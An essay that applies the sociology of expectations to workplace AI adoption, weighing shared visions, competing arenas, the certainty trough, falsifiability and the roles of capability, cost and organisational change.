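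General visions of a technology and expectations about specific projects can differ, and both can still matter. In case studies of business-to-business online trade, Konrad (2001, *Electronic Commerce*) found considerable uncertainty about specific projects even though people largely shared the overall vision. Borup and Konrad similarly describe a hierarchy in information technology, with general visions that most people follow and more local expectations beneath them. Expectations about one project can also draw on familiar ideas. Konrad (2008, *Dynamics of Type-based Scenarios of Use*) traced how designers of interactive television and electronic marketplaces imagined future users from widespread ideas about existing technologies.

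This reply preserves the claim that people share an expectation, but only by making the expectation vague. Almost everyone in an office may agree that AI will matter, including the managing director who wants to halve the staff and the clerk who wants help with emails. We can't predict from that agreement how much AI either of them will use.

Another reply is that expectations compete in arenas, settings where people put forward and judge rival claims. *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies*, a case study of materials for storing hydrogen in cars, calls those who promote a technology "enactors" and those who compare the claims "selectors". *Competing expectations* used 263 articles to trace the rivalry between three ways of storing hydrogen on board. People in an arena can disagree about the future as long as they pay attention to the same debate, much as the Belgian experts all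 argued about job destruction.

*Credible expectations*, a study of the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme, finds that promoters make their claims more convincing by pointing to the technology's past progress, describing a path to further improvement, and connecting the result to something society needs. A company selling AI agents to a hospital could do the same by showing that its agents complete longer tasks than they did last year, explaining how they will improve, and promising to relieve a shortage of nurses. Rival companies can make the same kinds of argument, so the hospital still has to choose between their claims.

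The idea of arenas fits AI at work better than a single shared expectation does, because it draws attention to who gets to take part. In most firms, a supplier promotes the software and senior managers select it. The employees who will use it may not be present, and only 27% of individual contributors thought that employees' views shaped such decisions. Employees' expectations can then affect how the software is used without having affected its purchase. But newspapers report mainly on the public contest, so anyone who uses the idea of arenas can't assume that media coverage shows what everyone expects.

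Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough goes further by predicting who will disagree with whom. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argued that a technology's users are more confident in it than its producers are, so confidence doesn't simply rise with closeness to the technology. This could explain why an executive who sees only finished reports is more confident about AI than the engineer who maintains the system.

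The technology experts in Belgium don't fit this pattern well. They were closer to the technology than any other group in the survey, but they were also the most optimistic and believed most strongly that AI would assist workers. Brown and Michael's exception for scientists who are raising money may cover some of them, but a model that allows producers to be either uncertain or confident doesn't rule out much.

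### Whether any result could count against the theory

Critics can also object that the sociology of expectations as a whole explains outcomes after the event without predicting them. If firms rush to buy AI after a wave of publicity, researchers can call the publicity a self-fulfilling prophecy. If firms hold back, researchers can point to disappointment or a self-defeating prophecy. If nothing happens, they can say the expectation wasn't really collective.

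Suppose the theory gives each of these outcomes a probability of one third, as would someone who knows nothing about the subject. Then none of the outcomes can support the theory, because the theory gives each the same probability as that person would.

The definition of a collective expectation can make this worse. Borup and Konrad write that influential visions and expectations are "always shared between actors". This may well be true as an observation, because a promise that nobody else accepts rarely attracts money. But a researcher argues in a circle if they infer from an expectation's influence that people shared it, and then use the sharing to explain the influence. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure how widely people share an expectation before looking at what they did.

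Memory is also a problem because, as Brown and Michael note, people commonly redefine their past expectations to fit what happened. Suppose a manager who expected little from AI in 2023 bought it anyway, and it worked. By 2026 the manager may remember having been confident, and an interviewer will conclude that confidence led to the purchase. Studies that choose technologies because they were hyped can mislead in a similar way.

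A defender could say that the field mainly offers concepts for interpreting cases, and that a concept such as rumour doesn't need to yield falsifiable predictions. This is reasonable as long as sociologists don't also claim to know how an expectation gap will affect adoption. Historians can usefully explain how a rumour started a bank run without being able to predict which bank will fail next.

The charge is also too sweeping, because specific claims in the field can fail, and some have. Experiments that changed beliefs about AI didn't increase Danish workers' use of ChatGPT or measurably affect German tax advisers' hiring. A useful prediction about AI at work would specify whose expectation matters, whether they have to hold it themselves or only think that others do, and what should happen by what date. For example, if managers in half of a company's offices learn that their staff are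 much less enthusiastic about AI than they had assumed, those offices should spend more on training than the rest within six months. If they don't, the managers' misperception was probably less important than it seemed.

### Capability, cost and organisational change

A different objection is that expectations have some influence, but other things, most obviously capability, determine how fast AI spreads. Publicity could not have persuaded law firms to use a chatbot to write contracts in 2015, because no chatbot could do so.

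Cost can matter just as much. Suppose an insurer spends $20 of staff time on each claim. An AI agent could handle the claim for $15, but checking its work would take another $8 of staff time, so the total is $23 and the insurer has no reason to switch. If the agent's price falls to $5, the total falls to $13 and the insurer saves $7 a claim. It may then adopt the agent even if nobody there has changed their mind about the future of AI.

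Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on organisations. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This continues an argument that two of them made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

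Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove institutional obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They place many heads of AI companies in the first group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. If they are right, the promissory narratives that attract the most attention leave out the main factor in how quickly workplaces change.

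BCG's survey (2026) contains an example of an organisational obstacle. Among frontline employees who regularly used AI, 42% said it saved them at least a full working day each week. But 66% got little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half didn't put it into strategic work. The software was already useful to these workers, but they lacked a manager with a plan for the time it saved. BCG sells help with making such plans, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, and employees may overestimate the time they save.

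Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to verify and its abilities on open-ended ones. This gap could explain some of the disagreement between occupations without reference to the media. A software developer can run a test to see whether the AI's code works, while a therapist has no quick test for good advice. Their expectations may differ because of what they have seen AI do in their own work.

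The objection is strong against the view that publicity alone drives adoption, but weaker against the claim that expectations make some difference, because organisational change depends partly on what people expect. Managers redesign jobs when they think the effort will pay off, and staff cooperate more readily if they don't expect to lose their jobs. Kapoor and colleagues count political pushback among the obstacles to AI, and people push back partly because of what they expect to happen.

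To find out how much expectations add to adoption, researchers could compare offices that have the same software, price and training but whose staff expect different things from AI. However, a company whose managers expect a lot from AI will probably pay for more training, so comparing only offices with equal training could hide part of the effect of expectations.
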